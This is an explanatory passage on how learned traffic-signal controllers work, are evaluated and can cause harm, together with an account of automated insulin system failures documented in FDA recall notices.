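In reinforcement learning, the controller learns its own timing rule by trial and error. The *state* is the information available to the controller when it makes a choice, such as the queue in each lane and the current phase. The *action* is that choice. In about 62% of the studies in a review that Fang and Sadeh cite, the controller chooses the next phase and its duration; in most of the others, it adjusts timings within a cycle. The *reward* is the score for the action, most commonly based on queue length. For example, a designer might set the reward at −14 when 14 vehicles are still waiting.

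A controller that maximized only the next reward would ignore the traffic it pushes onto the next junction. Many methods therefore learn a *Q-value* for each action, which includes the value of what follows:

*Q*(state, action) = reward + *γ* × (best *Q*-value in the next state)

The discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The full formula averages over possible next states, because nobody knows exactly which cars will arrive. Take the junction from the max-pressure example, with *γ* at 0.9 and some invented values for the future:

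- North-south green: −14 + 0.9 × (−60) = −68
- East-west green: −15 + 0.9 × (−50) = −60

The controller again gives east-west traffic the green light, even though this leaves one more vehicle waiting for now. An engineer wrote the downstream queue into the max-pressure rule, but this controller has to learn from experience that a full road ahead causes trouble later. It can learn this only if its training includes roads that fill up.

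The controller can't practically store a Q-value for every state, because eight lanes with queues of 0 to 20 cars each have about 38 billion possible combinations. Recent systems instead use a neural network to estimate the values or to produce the action directly. Ten junctions with four phases each have more than a million joint actions, so researchers usually give each junction its own controller and let neighboring controllers share information.

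Training nearly always happens in simulation. *FuzzyLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that traditional algorithms of this kind often need millions of interactions to learn a good policy. At a real junction, with one decision every 20 seconds, a million interactions would take about 230 days, and the early mistakes would delay drivers. SUMO, the most popular simulator for this research, models each vehicle's acceleration, braking and lane changes. CityFlow runs about 20 times faster because it simplifies the traffic.

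### Learned control on real streets

FuzzyLight is one of the few learned controllers with results from real junctions. A fixed rule picks the phase with the most waiting vehicles, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning sets only the length of the green. In the max-pressure example, FuzzyLight's rule would pick north-south, because it doesn't subtract the queue on the road beyond.

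The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the program multiplies by a reference time, the maximum lane length divided by the maximum speed. For a 300-meter lane and a speed of 15 meters per second, the reference time is 20 seconds, so an output of 0.6 gives a 12-second green. The program then keeps the result between a maximum and a minimum, which is the time pedestrians need to cross. If they need 15 seconds, the green lasts 15 seconds instead of 12. A badly trained network could therefore waste a lot of green time, but it couldn't leave pedestrians too little time to cross.

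FuzzyLight is also designed to handle noisy data. The sensors send a compressed description of where vehicles are waiting, and the controller filters out some of the transmission errors as it reconstructs the positions.

Li and colleagues tested their own system, FuzzyLight, across 22 junctions in two cities and report that it improved traffic efficiency by up to 48% over expert-designed timings. "Up to" suggests that 48% is a best case, but the paper's abstract omits those words. FuzzyLight works out each phase and its duration from live sensor data, so it is a design for direct control.

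Traffic-R1 is a language model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Zou, Yang and colleagues trained it in two stages (*Traffic-R1*, 2025). They first trained it on 3,000 traffic situations for which human experts had approved or corrected the choice of phase. They then had it control a simulated grid of 16 junctions and rewarded it for shorter queues and waits. The model receives a written description of the traffic, writes out its reasoning and names a phase. It can also take in a written report of a crash or an approaching ambulance, which ordinary controllers cannot.

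The paper's appendix describes Traffic-R1's role as closer to advice than direct control, although the abstract describes the model as managing signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day. A separate program forecasts the next day's traffic from 30 days of data, Traffic-R1 drafts a timing plan, and experts at the traffic authority review and approve it. The model changes signals immediately only during incidents, under expert supervision. Zou and colleagues explain that regulation and safety requirements make fully online control by the model infeasible. In the abstract, they also report that average queues are more than 5% shorter and operators' workload is down by more than half.

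The researchers field-tested Traffic-R1 at 10 junctions in an unnamed Chinese city. For six weeks, they alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and manual control by operators, and measured weekday evening peaks. With Traffic-R1, average queues fell from 34.5 to 31.3, or 9.3%, and the longest queues fell by 4.4%. Operators' daily work fell from over two hours to over half an hour. Alternating weeks guards against a steady change in traffic over the test period, but it gives each method only about 15 evenings, so a holiday or a few days of rain could account for part of the difference in average queues. Three of the seven authors list an affiliation with PCITECH, a technology company.

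There is also good reason to keep people involved during incidents. On 200 written incident examples, the model's choice matched what traffic managers had done 85% of the time. Some of its other choices may have been reasonable, but a supervisor would still want to see them before they took effect.

Beijing appears to have gone further and given AI direct control of the lights. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes a system at 19 junctions in Haidian district. A large AI model analyzes traffic volumes, queues and congestion, and can generate about 200 candidate timing plans within 50 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to compare them. When a junction is congested, the system automatically lengthens the green by 1 to 15 seconds. A local official also describes the AI as controlling the lights.

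At 13 of the junctions, average speeds reportedly rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%. Beijing Daily contrasts the system with timings that stay the same all day, but it doesn't identify who evaluated the results or which periods were compared. People's Daily Online's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026) repeats the figures and credits the state broadcaster CCTV, so it isn't independent confirmation.

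A second Beijing system is harder to classify. ITHome's *高德发布“云控红绿灯”系统* reports that the mapping company Amap sends timing suggestions to the traffic police for nearly 100 junctions. Like Google's Green Light, the system relies on data from users of the company's navigation app, so the city doesn't have to install new cameras. An engineer could take time to consider some of the suggestions, such as giving southbound traffic its own green light.

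Others seem to take effect within moments. People's Daily Online's *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (2026) opens with a driver who learns from his phone that the green light has been extended by 10 seconds and that he should make it through. Police would have little time to review such an extension, so the software may well send it straight to the signal.

Hong Kong reports smaller gains from adjusting signals in real time. Its transport secretary says the system cuts average waiting time by 5% to 10%, or 2 to 4 seconds for a driver who would otherwise wait 40 seconds (United Daily News, *香港路口擴大安裝「實時交通燈號調節系統」 節省車輛等候時間*). The system also accounts for waiting pedestrians. The government plans to install it at about 50 junctions and later at more than 200.

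| System | Who decides | Reported gain | Source of the figure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzyLight | Software, by design | Up to 48% better traffic efficiency | Its researchers | Expert-designed timings |
| Traffic-R1 | People approve routine plans and supervise incident changes | 9.3% shorter average queues | Its researchers | Manual control |
| Haidian, Beijing | Software | 21% higher speeds | No evaluator named | Apparently the earlier fixed timings |
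| Amap, Beijing | Police, at least formally | 19.4% less time stopped | The company | Timings before the changes |
| Hong Kong | Software | 5–10% shorter waits | The government | Waits before the new system |

These percentages reflect the old timings as much as the new software. A junction with a ten-year-old plan is easy to improve, and Boston's 13.5% cut in delay came from recommendations that engineers entered by hand. None of the reported gains comes from a comparison with a well-tuned system such as SCOOT or with max-pressure, so the field results can't show how much the learning contributed.

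### Why most learned controllers stay in simulation

Fang and Sadeh tried to close this gap by working with Econolite, a supplier whose products, they say, control more than two-thirds of US intersections. In their report, which uses congestion figures from 2021, they found no field deployment of reinforcement learning for traffic signals. FuzzyLight's trial came later. They tested controllers in a detailed simulation of Strongsville, Ohio, and developed new ones that engineers would find easier to interpret, but even with Econolite's help they did not deploy any on real streets.

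Simulators provide better data than streets do, which is part of the trouble. A simulated controller can know the exact position of every car, while real loop detectors wear out and cameras work poorly at night and in bad weather. In a review that Fang and Sadeh cite, 67% of the papers specified no source for their data. Some researchers add random errors during training so that the controller learns to cope with them, but the errors have to resemble those at the junction where it will work.

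Learned controllers that coordinate with neighboring signals also depend on messages arriving on time. Most US signal systems pass information between a traffic management center, a regional controller and the local signals. The equipment varies in age, and agencies report that weak connections lose or delay data. A controller trained with perfect communication may not have learned what to do when data is late or missing.

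The simulated traffic is often too simple as well. Of 160 papers on reinforcement learning for signals, only three accounted for vehicles other than private ones, and only one accounted for pedestrians. If the reward counts only cars, letting people cross does nothing to increase it. Designers can set a minimum crossing time so that pedestrians have long enough to cross, but the reward still doesn't depend on how long they wait.

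A transport agency also has to be able to check and adjust the result. An engineer can look up why an actuated signal held its green for 40 seconds, but can't get a comparable explanation from a neural network's weights. Fang and Sadeh describe two partial remedies. One is to approximate the network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. The other is to pass the network's output through ordinary signal rules, which correct any command that breaks them. The decision tree helps only as far as it matches the network, and the rules can ensure that a timing is allowed but not that it is good.

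Controllers may also need retraining for each new road network. Zou and colleagues trained five earlier learned controllers on one network, then tested them on simulated traffic from different networks in the cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. In one Jinan test, the average travel time was 472 seconds with a controller called CoLight and 274 with max-pressure. When CoLight was trained on the test traffic, its average fell to 272.

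That would be strong evidence for the retraining problem, but the numbers look odd. The paper gives travel times to a hundredth of a second, yet the results with and without local training differ by a whole number of seconds in 24 of the 25 combinations of five controllers and five sets of traffic. CoLight's figures, for example, are 472.44 and 272.44. Separate simulations would almost never produce that pattern, so someone needs to reproduce these results before anyone relies on them. The paper also claims that Traffic-R1 beat every rival, including those with local training, but its table shows one of them with shorter travel times on three of the five sets.

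Cost probably matters too, though it gets less attention in this research. A learned controller needs working detectors, reliable communication links and staff who can maintain them. Conventional adaptive control has much the same requirements and is still rare in the US.

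## How have automated insulin systems failed?

Automated insulin systems have years of daily use behind them, and US recall notices describe much of what has gone wrong. In a recall, the maker either takes a device back or corrects it, often with new software. FDA puts each recall in a class. Class I is the most serious, for faults with a reasonable chance of causing serious injury or death, while Class II faults are more likely to cause temporary harm. (Device classes run the other way, with the riskiest devices in Class III.)

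Many notices also include the number of injuries that the maker has reported in connection with a fault. These numbers don't prove that the fault caused each injury. They also can't be used to calculate injury rates, because nobody knows how many people used a faulty device or for how long.

### Sensors that read too low

In November 2025, Abbott told customers to throw away certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could show glucose as lower than it was. By January 7, 2026, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths. According to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, someone who trusts false low readings for long enough could come to harm by eating too much carbohydrate, or by skipping or delaying insulin.

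The person in the earlier dosing example aims for 110 mg/dL, and each unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 40. If their glucose is 190 and the sensor reads 80 too low, they see 110 and take no insulin. If their glucose is 145, the same error makes them see 65, and they eat 15 grams of sugar to treat hypoglycemia they don't have, which raises their glucose to about 205.

A controller with the same sensor does harm by withholding insulin. At a reading of 110 it adds no correction, so true glucose can stay at 190 indefinitely. At a reading of 65, many controllers sharply reduce or stop background insulin. The controller does less damage than a person in one respect, because it can't eat in response to the false low, but it also withholds insulin at night, when a sleeping person would have left the pump alone. In a hybrid system, the wearer can eat to treat the false low while the pump withholds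 insulin.

The FDA advises people to check a sensor reading with a blood glucose meter when the reading doesn't match their symptoms or expectations. The controller usually has only the one sensor and no information about symptoms to compare it with.

The injury totals don't distinguish between decisions made by a person and those made by a controller. FDA's notice gives instructions for people who use the sensors with a connected insulin delivery device, so some wearers may have had one. Connecting sensors to pumps is also becoming more common. Tandem Diabetes Care (2026) made its t:slim X2 pump compatible with the Libre 3 Plus in four European markets in the second quarter of 2026.

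### How a falsely high reading repeats

A sensor that reads too high makes the controller give extra insulin. In the earlier example, the sensor read 190, 1.2 units were still active, and the controller gave 0.48 units. If that reading were 40 too high, true glucose would be only 150. With a correct reading, the controller would have given nothing, and glucose would have settled at 102.

Insulin takes a while to act, so the reading may still be close to 190 for the next few cycles. The table assumes it stays there and ignores the small amount of insulin the body uses up in that time.

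| Cycle | Insulin on board before the dose (units) | New dose (units) | Where true glucose is heading (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 83 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.19 | 75 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 0.08 | 72 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 0.03 | 71 |

The doses shrink because the controller subtracts the insulin it has already given. They add up to 0.8 units, which lowers true glucose to the hypoglycemia threshold of 70. If the sensor read too high by 80 instead of 40, the same doses would lower true glucose to 30, which is a medical emergency.

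The harm can then start again. A person who feels shaky at 70 might eat 10 grams of sugar, which raises their glucose to 110. The sensor shows 150, so the controller delivers as much as one more unit of insulin over the next few cycles and brings them back to 70. The controller will keep undoing the treatment until somebody replaces the sensor or switches off the automation.

How fast this happens depends on the product. MiniMed (2026), which now sells SmartGuard, says its system can deliver correction doses every five minutes. Tandem's limit of one automatic correction an hour would slow the repetition, although its software can still raise the background rate between corrections.

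### Two faults in dosing software

Tandem has recalled its Control-IQ+ software twice because of faults in how it calculated doses. The first recall, in February 2025, concerned how version 7.9 handled a temporary loss of contact between the pump and the glucose monitor. The software fills the gap by interpolation, estimating the missing values from the readings on either side. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), the software got the glucose trend wrong if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin.

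The cause may be the way the software stored numbers, since 255 is the largest whole number that fits in one byte of computer memory. A program that tries to store 260 in one byte can end up with 4. FDA doesn't say that this happened, but it would explain why the error could go in both directions.

Say that glucose was 260 mg/dL before a 20-minute gap in readings and 200 after it. It is falling by 3 mg/dL per minute, so the software's 30-minute forecast should be about 110. If the 260 became a 4, glucose would appear to be rising by almost 10 mg/dL per minute, and the forecast would be 494. If the high reading came after the gap instead, the same error would make the software infer a steep fall and withhold insulin from someone who needed it.

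Tandem phoned affected customers on February 28 and told them to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately. Their pumps then delivered insulin at the background rates users had programmed. The FDA lists only 85 affected pumps, which suggests that Tandem caught the fault early in the release. But that number comes from the entry for the Mobi pump and may leave out t:slim X2 pumps with the same software.

The second recall began on August 5, 2025, and covered 122,958 units, far more than the first. RegDataLab (2025), a site that republishes FDA data, lists t:slim X2 and Mobi pumps running version 7.9.0.1 and t:slim X2 pumps running version 7.10.1. When these pumps were paired with Dexcom's G7 glucose monitor, a software defect could set off an unexpected automatic correction dose. The entry includes no explanation of what triggered the defect.

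The harm from an unwanted dose depends on the user's glucose at the time. For the person in the example, an extra 0.48 units lowers glucose by 19 mg/dL, which is harmless at 150 but causes hypoglycemia at 85. FDA classifies recalls by the likely harm to a user, not the number of users. It put the February recall in the more serious Class I and the August recall in Class II, even though the August recall covered about 1,400 times as many product units. Neither recall entry gives a count of injuries.

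### Insulin that never arrives

A pump can fail to deliver insulin even when the controller chooses the right dose. An Omnipod 5 Pod is a small pump that sticks to the skin and delivers insulin through a soft tube, the cannula. On March 12, 2026, its maker, Insulet, warned that damage during manufacturing might have torn the part of the cannula inside some Pods, letting insulin leak into the Pod. By April 17, the company had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*. The recall covered 1,240,115 units.

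The controller counts leaked insulin as insulin on board, as it does when a tube has come loose. Suppose 40% of every dose leaks out. In the example, the controller calculates that 1.2 units are active, but only 0.72 are in the body, and only 0.29 of the next 0.48 units will reach it. Glucose falls from 190 to about 150 instead of 123.

Feedback partly compensates for a leak. When glucose stays high, the controller increases insulin delivery, and some of the extra reaches the wearer, who may therefore not notice a small leak. With a large leak, the controller eventually reaches its limit on automatic insulin delivery, and the system issues an Automated Delivery Restriction alert. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026) explains that this alert responds to persistently high glucose and doesn't detect the leak itself. The Pod can also short-circuit if enough insulin reaches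 its electronics, in which case it sounds a hazard alarm and stops, but some leaks trigger neither the alert nor the alarm.

The FDA warns that the risk is higher for people who use several affected Pods in a row. This is quite likely because all the Pods in a box come from the same lot. Switching to a sound Pod may pose a second danger. If the controller has raised its estimate of the person's daily insulin needs to make up for the leak, it could briefly deliver too much insulin. The FDA doesn't mention this danger, and delivery limits would reduce it.

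This recall also shows why injury counts are a poor measure of how often injuries happen. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet recalls certain Omnipod 5 pumps over insulin leak risks* reported that Insulet knew of 18 serious cases when it announced the recall. Five weeks later the count was 476. Some of the new cases may have happened in those weeks, but much of the increase probably came from people who reported earlier injuries after reading the warning, and from the lots that Insulet added to the recall in April.

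On May 26, Insulet announced another problem with Pods, which it describes as separate from the March one. This time the tear was in the cannula between the Pod and the skin, so insulin leaked outside the body, where a user might feel or smell it. About 7 million Pods were affected, although about 60% of them had already been used or had expired. By May 20, the company had reported 24 serious injuries and no deaths. In July, FDA's second *Insulin Pump Recall* notice of 2026 classified the recall as Class I.

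The May recall also covered two older products, Omnipod DASH and Omnipod Eros, which don't adjust insulin automatically, however high glucose goes. Automation didn't cause the leak, and it may have helped some people find it, because the Automated Delivery Restriction alert works only in the Omnipod 5's automated mode.

### Checks that stop a working pump

Pumps check themselves for faults and usually stop when they detect one, so a false detection can interrupt insulin delivery. The largest injury count among these cases comes from false detections in Tandem's Mobi pump, which checks for occlusions, or blockages in the insulin's path. Newsroom America (2026), relaying an FDA notice, reports that certain Mobi pumps could detect an occlusion when nothing was blocked. The pump then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By October 28, 2026, Tandem had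 reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

Stopping makes sense when the blockage is real, because the insulin isn't getting through anyway and pressure behind the blockage could later push out an unplanned dose. When the blockage is false, stopping itself causes the harm. A person who needs 0.8 units an hour and sleeps through the alarm for five hours misses 4 units, enough to leave their glucose about 160 mg/dL higher. Pumps normally carry only fast-acting insulin, so the person has no long-acting dose to protect them from ketoacidosis.

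Even a very accurate test can raise regular false alarms if it runs often enough. If a pump tested itself for blockages every five minutes and gave a false alarm once in 10,000 tests, it would raise one about every 35 days. Its designers could make the test less sensitive, but it would then take longer to catch real blockages.

An earlier Mobi fault came from a different check, which monitors the current through the small motor that vibrates the pump to alert the wearer. According to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*, older versions of the software could wrongly detect a motor failure. The pump then displayed "Malfunction 12", stopped delivering insulin and became unusable. It also disconnected from the glucose monitor and the phone app, so the wearer lost both their insulin and the readings on the pump and app that would have shown the effect. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November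 4, 2025, and fixed the fault with a software update.

The pump shut down because of a fault in its vibration motor, even though the motor that pushes the insulin was still working. A broken vibration motor is arguably serious, since a pump that can't get the wearer's attention is dangerous. But if the pump shuts down, the wearer has to notice an alert when part of the alert system may be broken. In another Tandem recall, the FDA warned that faulty wiring in the alarm speaker could also stop insulin delivery.

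Software outside the pump can also cause it to shut down. In 2024, version 2.7 of Tandem's iPhone app, which played no part in calculating doses, could repeatedly crash and restart, which increased Bluetooth communication. According to FDA, this could drain the pump's battery and shut the pump down sooner than the user expected. By April 15 of that year, Tandem had reported 224 injuries and no deaths to FDA.

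### Meals, exercise and illness

Other failures happen when the system works as designed but the user gives it wrong information or the body changes in a way the system can't measure.

The simplest failure is a wrong meal entry. Someone about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate might type 90. At one unit per 10 grams, the pump delivers 9 units of insulin instead of 6, and the extra 3 would lower glucose by 120 mg/dL. The controller can compensate only by cutting background insulin. If the background rate is 0.8 units an hour, holding back 3 units would take nearly four hours, and most of the meal dose will have acted by then.

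Forgetting to enter a meal usually leads to high glucose. MiniMed says its software can detect a meal and give additional insulin when the user's dose was missing or too small. This creates another, smaller risk, which is that the user remembers the meal later and gets too much insulin. If the pump has already given 2 units for the meal and the user then takes the full 6, the total is 2 units too many unless the dose calculation subtracts the first 2.

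Exercise and illness are examples of distribution shift because they change how strongly insulin acts. Suppose the person in the example goes for a run with glucose at 190 and 1.68 units active, and each unit now lowers glucose by 70 instead of 40. Glucose will fall toward 72 instead of 123, not counting the glucose that the muscles burn directly. The wearer can set a higher target before the run, but this only reduces the insulin still to come and can't undo the dose that the pump gave half an hour earlier.

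Illness usually makes insulin less effective. If each unit lowers glucose by only 25, the same 1.68 units bring it down to 148. The controller will add more, but it may reach its delivery limit while the person still needs insulin. Vomiting instead creates a risk of low glucose, because the person has lost the food but still has the insulin for it. A glucose monitor doesn't measure ketones. The controller also can't easily distinguish a fever from a torn cannula, because in both cases glucose stays high despite insulin. A person with a fever may need a larger dose, while a person with a torn cannula needs a new Pod.

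Users can also make mistakes because the instructions are wrong. The Czech user guide for Tandem's t:slim X2 pump told users to make sure the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin into the body, was connected. It should have told them to make sure the set was *not* connected. The FDA notes that anyone who followed the instruction could receive insulin by accident and become hypoglycemic. In January 2026, Tandem told customers to discard the guide.

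### Commands from an attacker

A pump that accepts commands by radio might also accept them from an attacker. In June 2019, the FDA warned that someone nearby with the right skills and equipment could connect wirelessly to certain older Medtronic MiniMed pumps and change their settings, making them deliver too much insulin or stop delivering it. Medtronic recalled the pumps. It couldn't adequately fix them with an update, so it offered patients newer models. The FDA knew of no confirmed case in which anyone had been harmed this way.

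The weakness was in how the pump checked who was sending a command. A better dosing algorithm would not have helped, because an attacker could bypass it. Some patients had sought out these old pumps because the pumps accepted outside commands, which let people connect home-built closed-loop software before commercial systems were widely available.

### Where the failures began

The table groups the cases by the part where each began. It excludes problems caused by incorrect data entry, exercise or illness because these don't lead to recalls.

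| Case | Where it began | Effect on insulin | Injuries reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libre 3 sensors | Sensor | Too little | 860 serious and seven deaths |
| Control-IQ+, February 2025 | Dosing software | Too much or too little | No figure |
| Control-IQ+, August 2025 | Dosing software | Too much | No figure |
| Omnipod 5, tear inside the Pod | Pump | Too little or none | 476 serious |
| Omnipod, tear above the skin | Pump | Too little | 24 serious |
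| Mobi, false blockage | Fault detector | None until restarted | 1,248 serious |
| Mobi, false motor failure | Fault detector | None | Four serious |
| Tandem's iPhone app | Phone app | None once the battery is flat | 224 |
| Older Medtronic pumps | Wireless link | Too much or none | None confirmed |

Only the two Control-IQ+ faults clearly came from the decision algorithm, and the first also required a gap in the sensor data. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), which copies FDA's entries, lists seven Tandem recalls dated between September 2025 and November 2026. One of them, for the unexpected correction dose, was about dosing decisions. The others involved phone apps, the Czech user guide and pumps that stopped. All three Class I recalls were for pumps that stopped.

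Recalls probably understate how often dosing algorithms fail, because these faults are less likely to reach the maker as complaints. Users can recognise and report a dead pump or a leaking Pod. But if an algorithm gives 10% too much insulin after exercise, the result looks like an ordinary bad night, and the wearer may blame the exercise, their dinner or themselves.

The cases are also weak evidence about machine learning. None of the notices attributes a failure to a learned model, but it isn't clear that any of these products uses one.

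## How could adaptive traffic signals cause harm?

Adaptive signals have no public record of failures comparable to the recall notices for insulin pumps, so most of the evidence about their dangers comes from simulations, detector tests and security research. Conflicting greens, a yellow or all-red that is too short, and too little time for people to cross can each cause a crash within seconds. Other hazards build up over minutes, such as a queue that grows until it reaches a railway crossing. Each of these hazards can start in the optimizer, a detector or the settings that people enter.

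| Hazard | Optimizer | Detector | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens | It controls single lamps, with no rule against the combination | Unlikely to cause this alone | Someone lists two crossing movements as compatible |
| Short yellow or all-red | It trims the interval to gain green time | It misses a late vehicle that should extend the all-red | Someone enters the wrong approach speed |
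| Short crossing time | It cuts pedestrian time to serve cars | It misses a slow walker who needs longer | Someone enters the wrong crossing length |
| Very long wait | Its reward gives little weight to a few users | It misses a cyclist | Nobody sets a maximum wait |
| Queue on the tracks or in an ambulance's way | It ignores where the queue ends | It covers only the front of the queue | Nobody connects the priority signal for trains or ambulances |
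| Frequent phase changes | Its reward has no penalty for stops | It flickers between "car" and "no car" | Someone sets the minimum green too short |

### Crashes within seconds

A yellow light has to last long enough for a driver who is too close to stop. Engineers often estimate it like this:

yellow time = reaction time + speed ÷ (2 × braking rate)

For a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 3.05 m/s², the yellow should last 3.3 seconds at 50 km/h and 4.6 seconds at 80 km/h. If someone enters 50 for a road where people drive at 80, the yellow lasts only 3.3 seconds. A car at 80 km/h covers 73 meters in that time but needs about 103 meters to stop. A driver who is between 73 and 103 meters from the junction when the light turns yellow can neither stop comfortably nor reach the junction before red.

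An optimizer could set the same short yellow even if nobody entered a wrong number. The two-phase junction described earlier has 70 seconds of green in an 80-second cycle. Cutting one second of yellow from each phase change would raise the green to 72 seconds, about 3% more. If the optimizer's reward were based only on delay, it would rise, with no penalty for the shorter yellow. Engineers therefore normally don't let the software control the yellow.

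Crossing times raise a similar problem because people walk at different speeds. At 3.5 feet per second, a common design speed in the US, a 32-foot crossing takes about 9 seconds. At 2.5 feet per second, it takes almost 13. Aly and ElAarag (2026) point out in *No Pedestrian Left Behind* that fixed timing can leave elderly, disabled or distracted people still in the road when the light changes. Their system monitors the crosswalk and extends the signal for people who need more time. If such a system only adds time, a person it misses still gets the ordinary crossing time. Software that shortened the crossing whenever its camera detected nobody would be much more dangerous.

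The safety hardware in the roadside cabinet blocks conflicting greens, but it can't help when the rules allow the dangerous combination.

### Legal greens that lead to collisions

At many junctions, drivers turning left get a green at the same time as oncoming traffic and have to find a gap. Engineers call this a *permitted* left turn. A *protected* left turn has its own phase, during which oncoming traffic waits. Protected turns usually prevent more crashes but move less traffic, so a controller that chooses between the two affects the crash risk even if every signal it shows is legal.

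In *CFLight*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a traffic signal controller in simulation, using a reward that penalizes both collisions and waiting time. When a simulated collision occurs, the program rewinds to the moment before it, and a neural network predicts what would have happened under other signal phases. In the paper's example, the actual phase led to two collisions and an alternative would have led to none, so the alternative earns a bonus of 2. The program then adds these predicted outcomes to the training data.

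The table gives average delay and the number of collisions for fixed timing, for ordinary reinforcement learning and for the main version of CFLight.

| Simulated roads | Fixed timing | Ordinary learning | CFLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented junction | 31.2 s, 7.6 collisions | 4.2 s, 19.0 | 8.7 s, 2.5 |
| Cologne, one junction | 67.3 s, 35.1 | 5.5 s, 40.1 | 20.3 s, 5.3 |
| Cologne, three junctions | 65.9 s, 22.0 | 7.4 s, 30.1 | 15.2 s, 14.1 |
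| Cologne, eight junctions | 110.3 s, 47.0 | 5.0 s, 64.3 | 12.3 s, 32.3 |

In every case, ordinary learning cut delay by more than 85% but caused more collisions than fixed timing. An agency that looked only at delay would have considered it a great success. CFLight had the fewest collisions in every case, but its delays were two to four times as long as those of ordinary learning.

The paper's headline figure, a 93.1% cut in collisions, comes from testing a different version of CFLight on the invented junction. Collisions fell from 19 to 1.3, but average delay rose from 4.2 to 29.9 seconds and 38% fewer vehicles got through. Even so, according to the paper's conclusion, the method also improved efficiency.

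Rewarding a controller only for avoiding collisions can also cause harm, because it can reduce collisions by keeping cars stationary. When Li and colleagues trained a controller this way, average delay at the Cologne junction reached 707 seconds, or nearly 12 minutes, and the number of vehicles getting through fell by almost half.

The collision counts are useful for comparing controllers but can't predict crashes on real streets. The researchers provoked collisions with a simulator setting that gives drivers a 40% chance of ignoring vehicles already in the junction, and they assumed accurate vehicle detection. Penalizing a controller for collisions also discourages dangerous choices without ruling them out. *SafeLight* (2022), an earlier project that added a model of traffic-safety rules to reinforcement learning, warns that even a well-trained model might not obey such rules in practice.

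### Pedestrians missing from the reward

If the reward counts only delay to cars, a pedestrian crossing phase that holds up ten cars for 15 seconds each is scored as a 150-second loss with no benefit. Counting pedestrian delay equally helps, but the phase still lowers the reward unless it saves pedestrians at least 150 seconds of waiting in total.

Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, designed a reward that heavily penalizes long waits for both pedestrians and vehicles. They simulated a 750-meter road through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina, where one learned controller ran all eight signals, one at a junction and seven at crossings between junctions. They estimated pedestrian numbers from the campus Wi-Fi logs and vehicle numbers from 21 minutes of video.

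The reward multiplies the number of people waiting by the longest wait, scales the result and uses it as an exponent. For one pedestrian at a mid-road crossing, with nobody waiting at the others, the penalty is:

penalty = *e*^(seconds waited ÷ 10)

The penalty for one person's wait is 7 after 20 seconds, 55 after 40 and 403 after 60, so the controller can't gain much by ignoring one person for long. However, the total penalty is capped at 100,000, which a lone pedestrian would reach after about 115 seconds. Once the total reaches the cap, more waiting by anyone adds nothing, so the reward stops guiding the controller when congestion is worst.

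At twice the measured demand, the learned controller cut the average wait from 6.0 seconds under fixed timing to 2.0 seconds per pedestrian, and from 42.6 to 20.5 seconds per vehicle. The fixed plan was easy to beat because it alternated 90-second greens at the junction, while the measured traffic was only 202 vehicles an hour alongside 2,223 pedestrians. At the measured demand, leaving the seven crossings without signals gave almost exactly the same waits as the learned controller. The argument for signals there is safety, since conflicts between drivers and pedestrians at unsignalized crossings increased steeply as traffic grew.

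The controller achieved the shorter waits partly by changing phase much more often, 284 times on average compared with 54 under the fixed plan. Each change can force drivers to stop, and more stops mean more chances for rear-end collisions. Poudel and colleagues did not include a penalty for phase changes in the controller's reward. They also found that queues at closely spaced signals spread back up the road when demand was high.

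The paper doesn't establish whether every pedestrian would have had enough time to cross. The fixed plan gives pedestrians at the mid-road crossings 16 seconds, 7 to start and 9 to finish. The paper describes no such minimum for the learned controller, which selects a signal phase every 10 seconds. A separate mechanism inserts 4 seconds of yellow before a red. If the controller ended a crossing phase after one 10-second step, a person who set off after 7 seconds at the design walking speed would still be 7 or 8 feet from the curb when the yellow ended. Designers could prevent this by making every crossing phase last at least two steps.

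### Queues in the wrong place

Total delay is also a poor measure when the location of a queue matters more than its length. A 90-meter stretch of road between a signal and a railway crossing holds about 12 cars. If 12 cars arrive in each 80-second cycle and the green lets only 10 through, the road fills in about eight minutes and the next car may stop on the tracks. A reward based on total delay counts that car's wait the same as any other car's.

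Many signals near railway crossings are linked to the railway, so an approaching train triggers a green light that lets vehicles clear the tracks. Many signals also give ambulances priority, and adaptive software has to let both trains and ambulances override it. An ambulance behind 20 cars gains little from a green light if the road beyond the junction is already full, so the controller may need to start clearing a path several junctions ahead. *VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing signal-control methods, both rule-based and learned, often struggle to generalize to safety-critical situations.

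### Traffic that was not in the training

Some hazards appear only when traffic changes. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) tested this at one simulated junction in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. Their controller could choose only between compatible pairs of phases and had to respect minimum green times and clearance intervals. They rewarded it for keeping the total delay of all vehicles low.

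One version trained on a single traffic pattern, A, and another on three patterns, A, B and C. Both were compared with vehicle-actuated control that was optimized separately for each test, a stronger benchmark than the fixed timing in the campus study.

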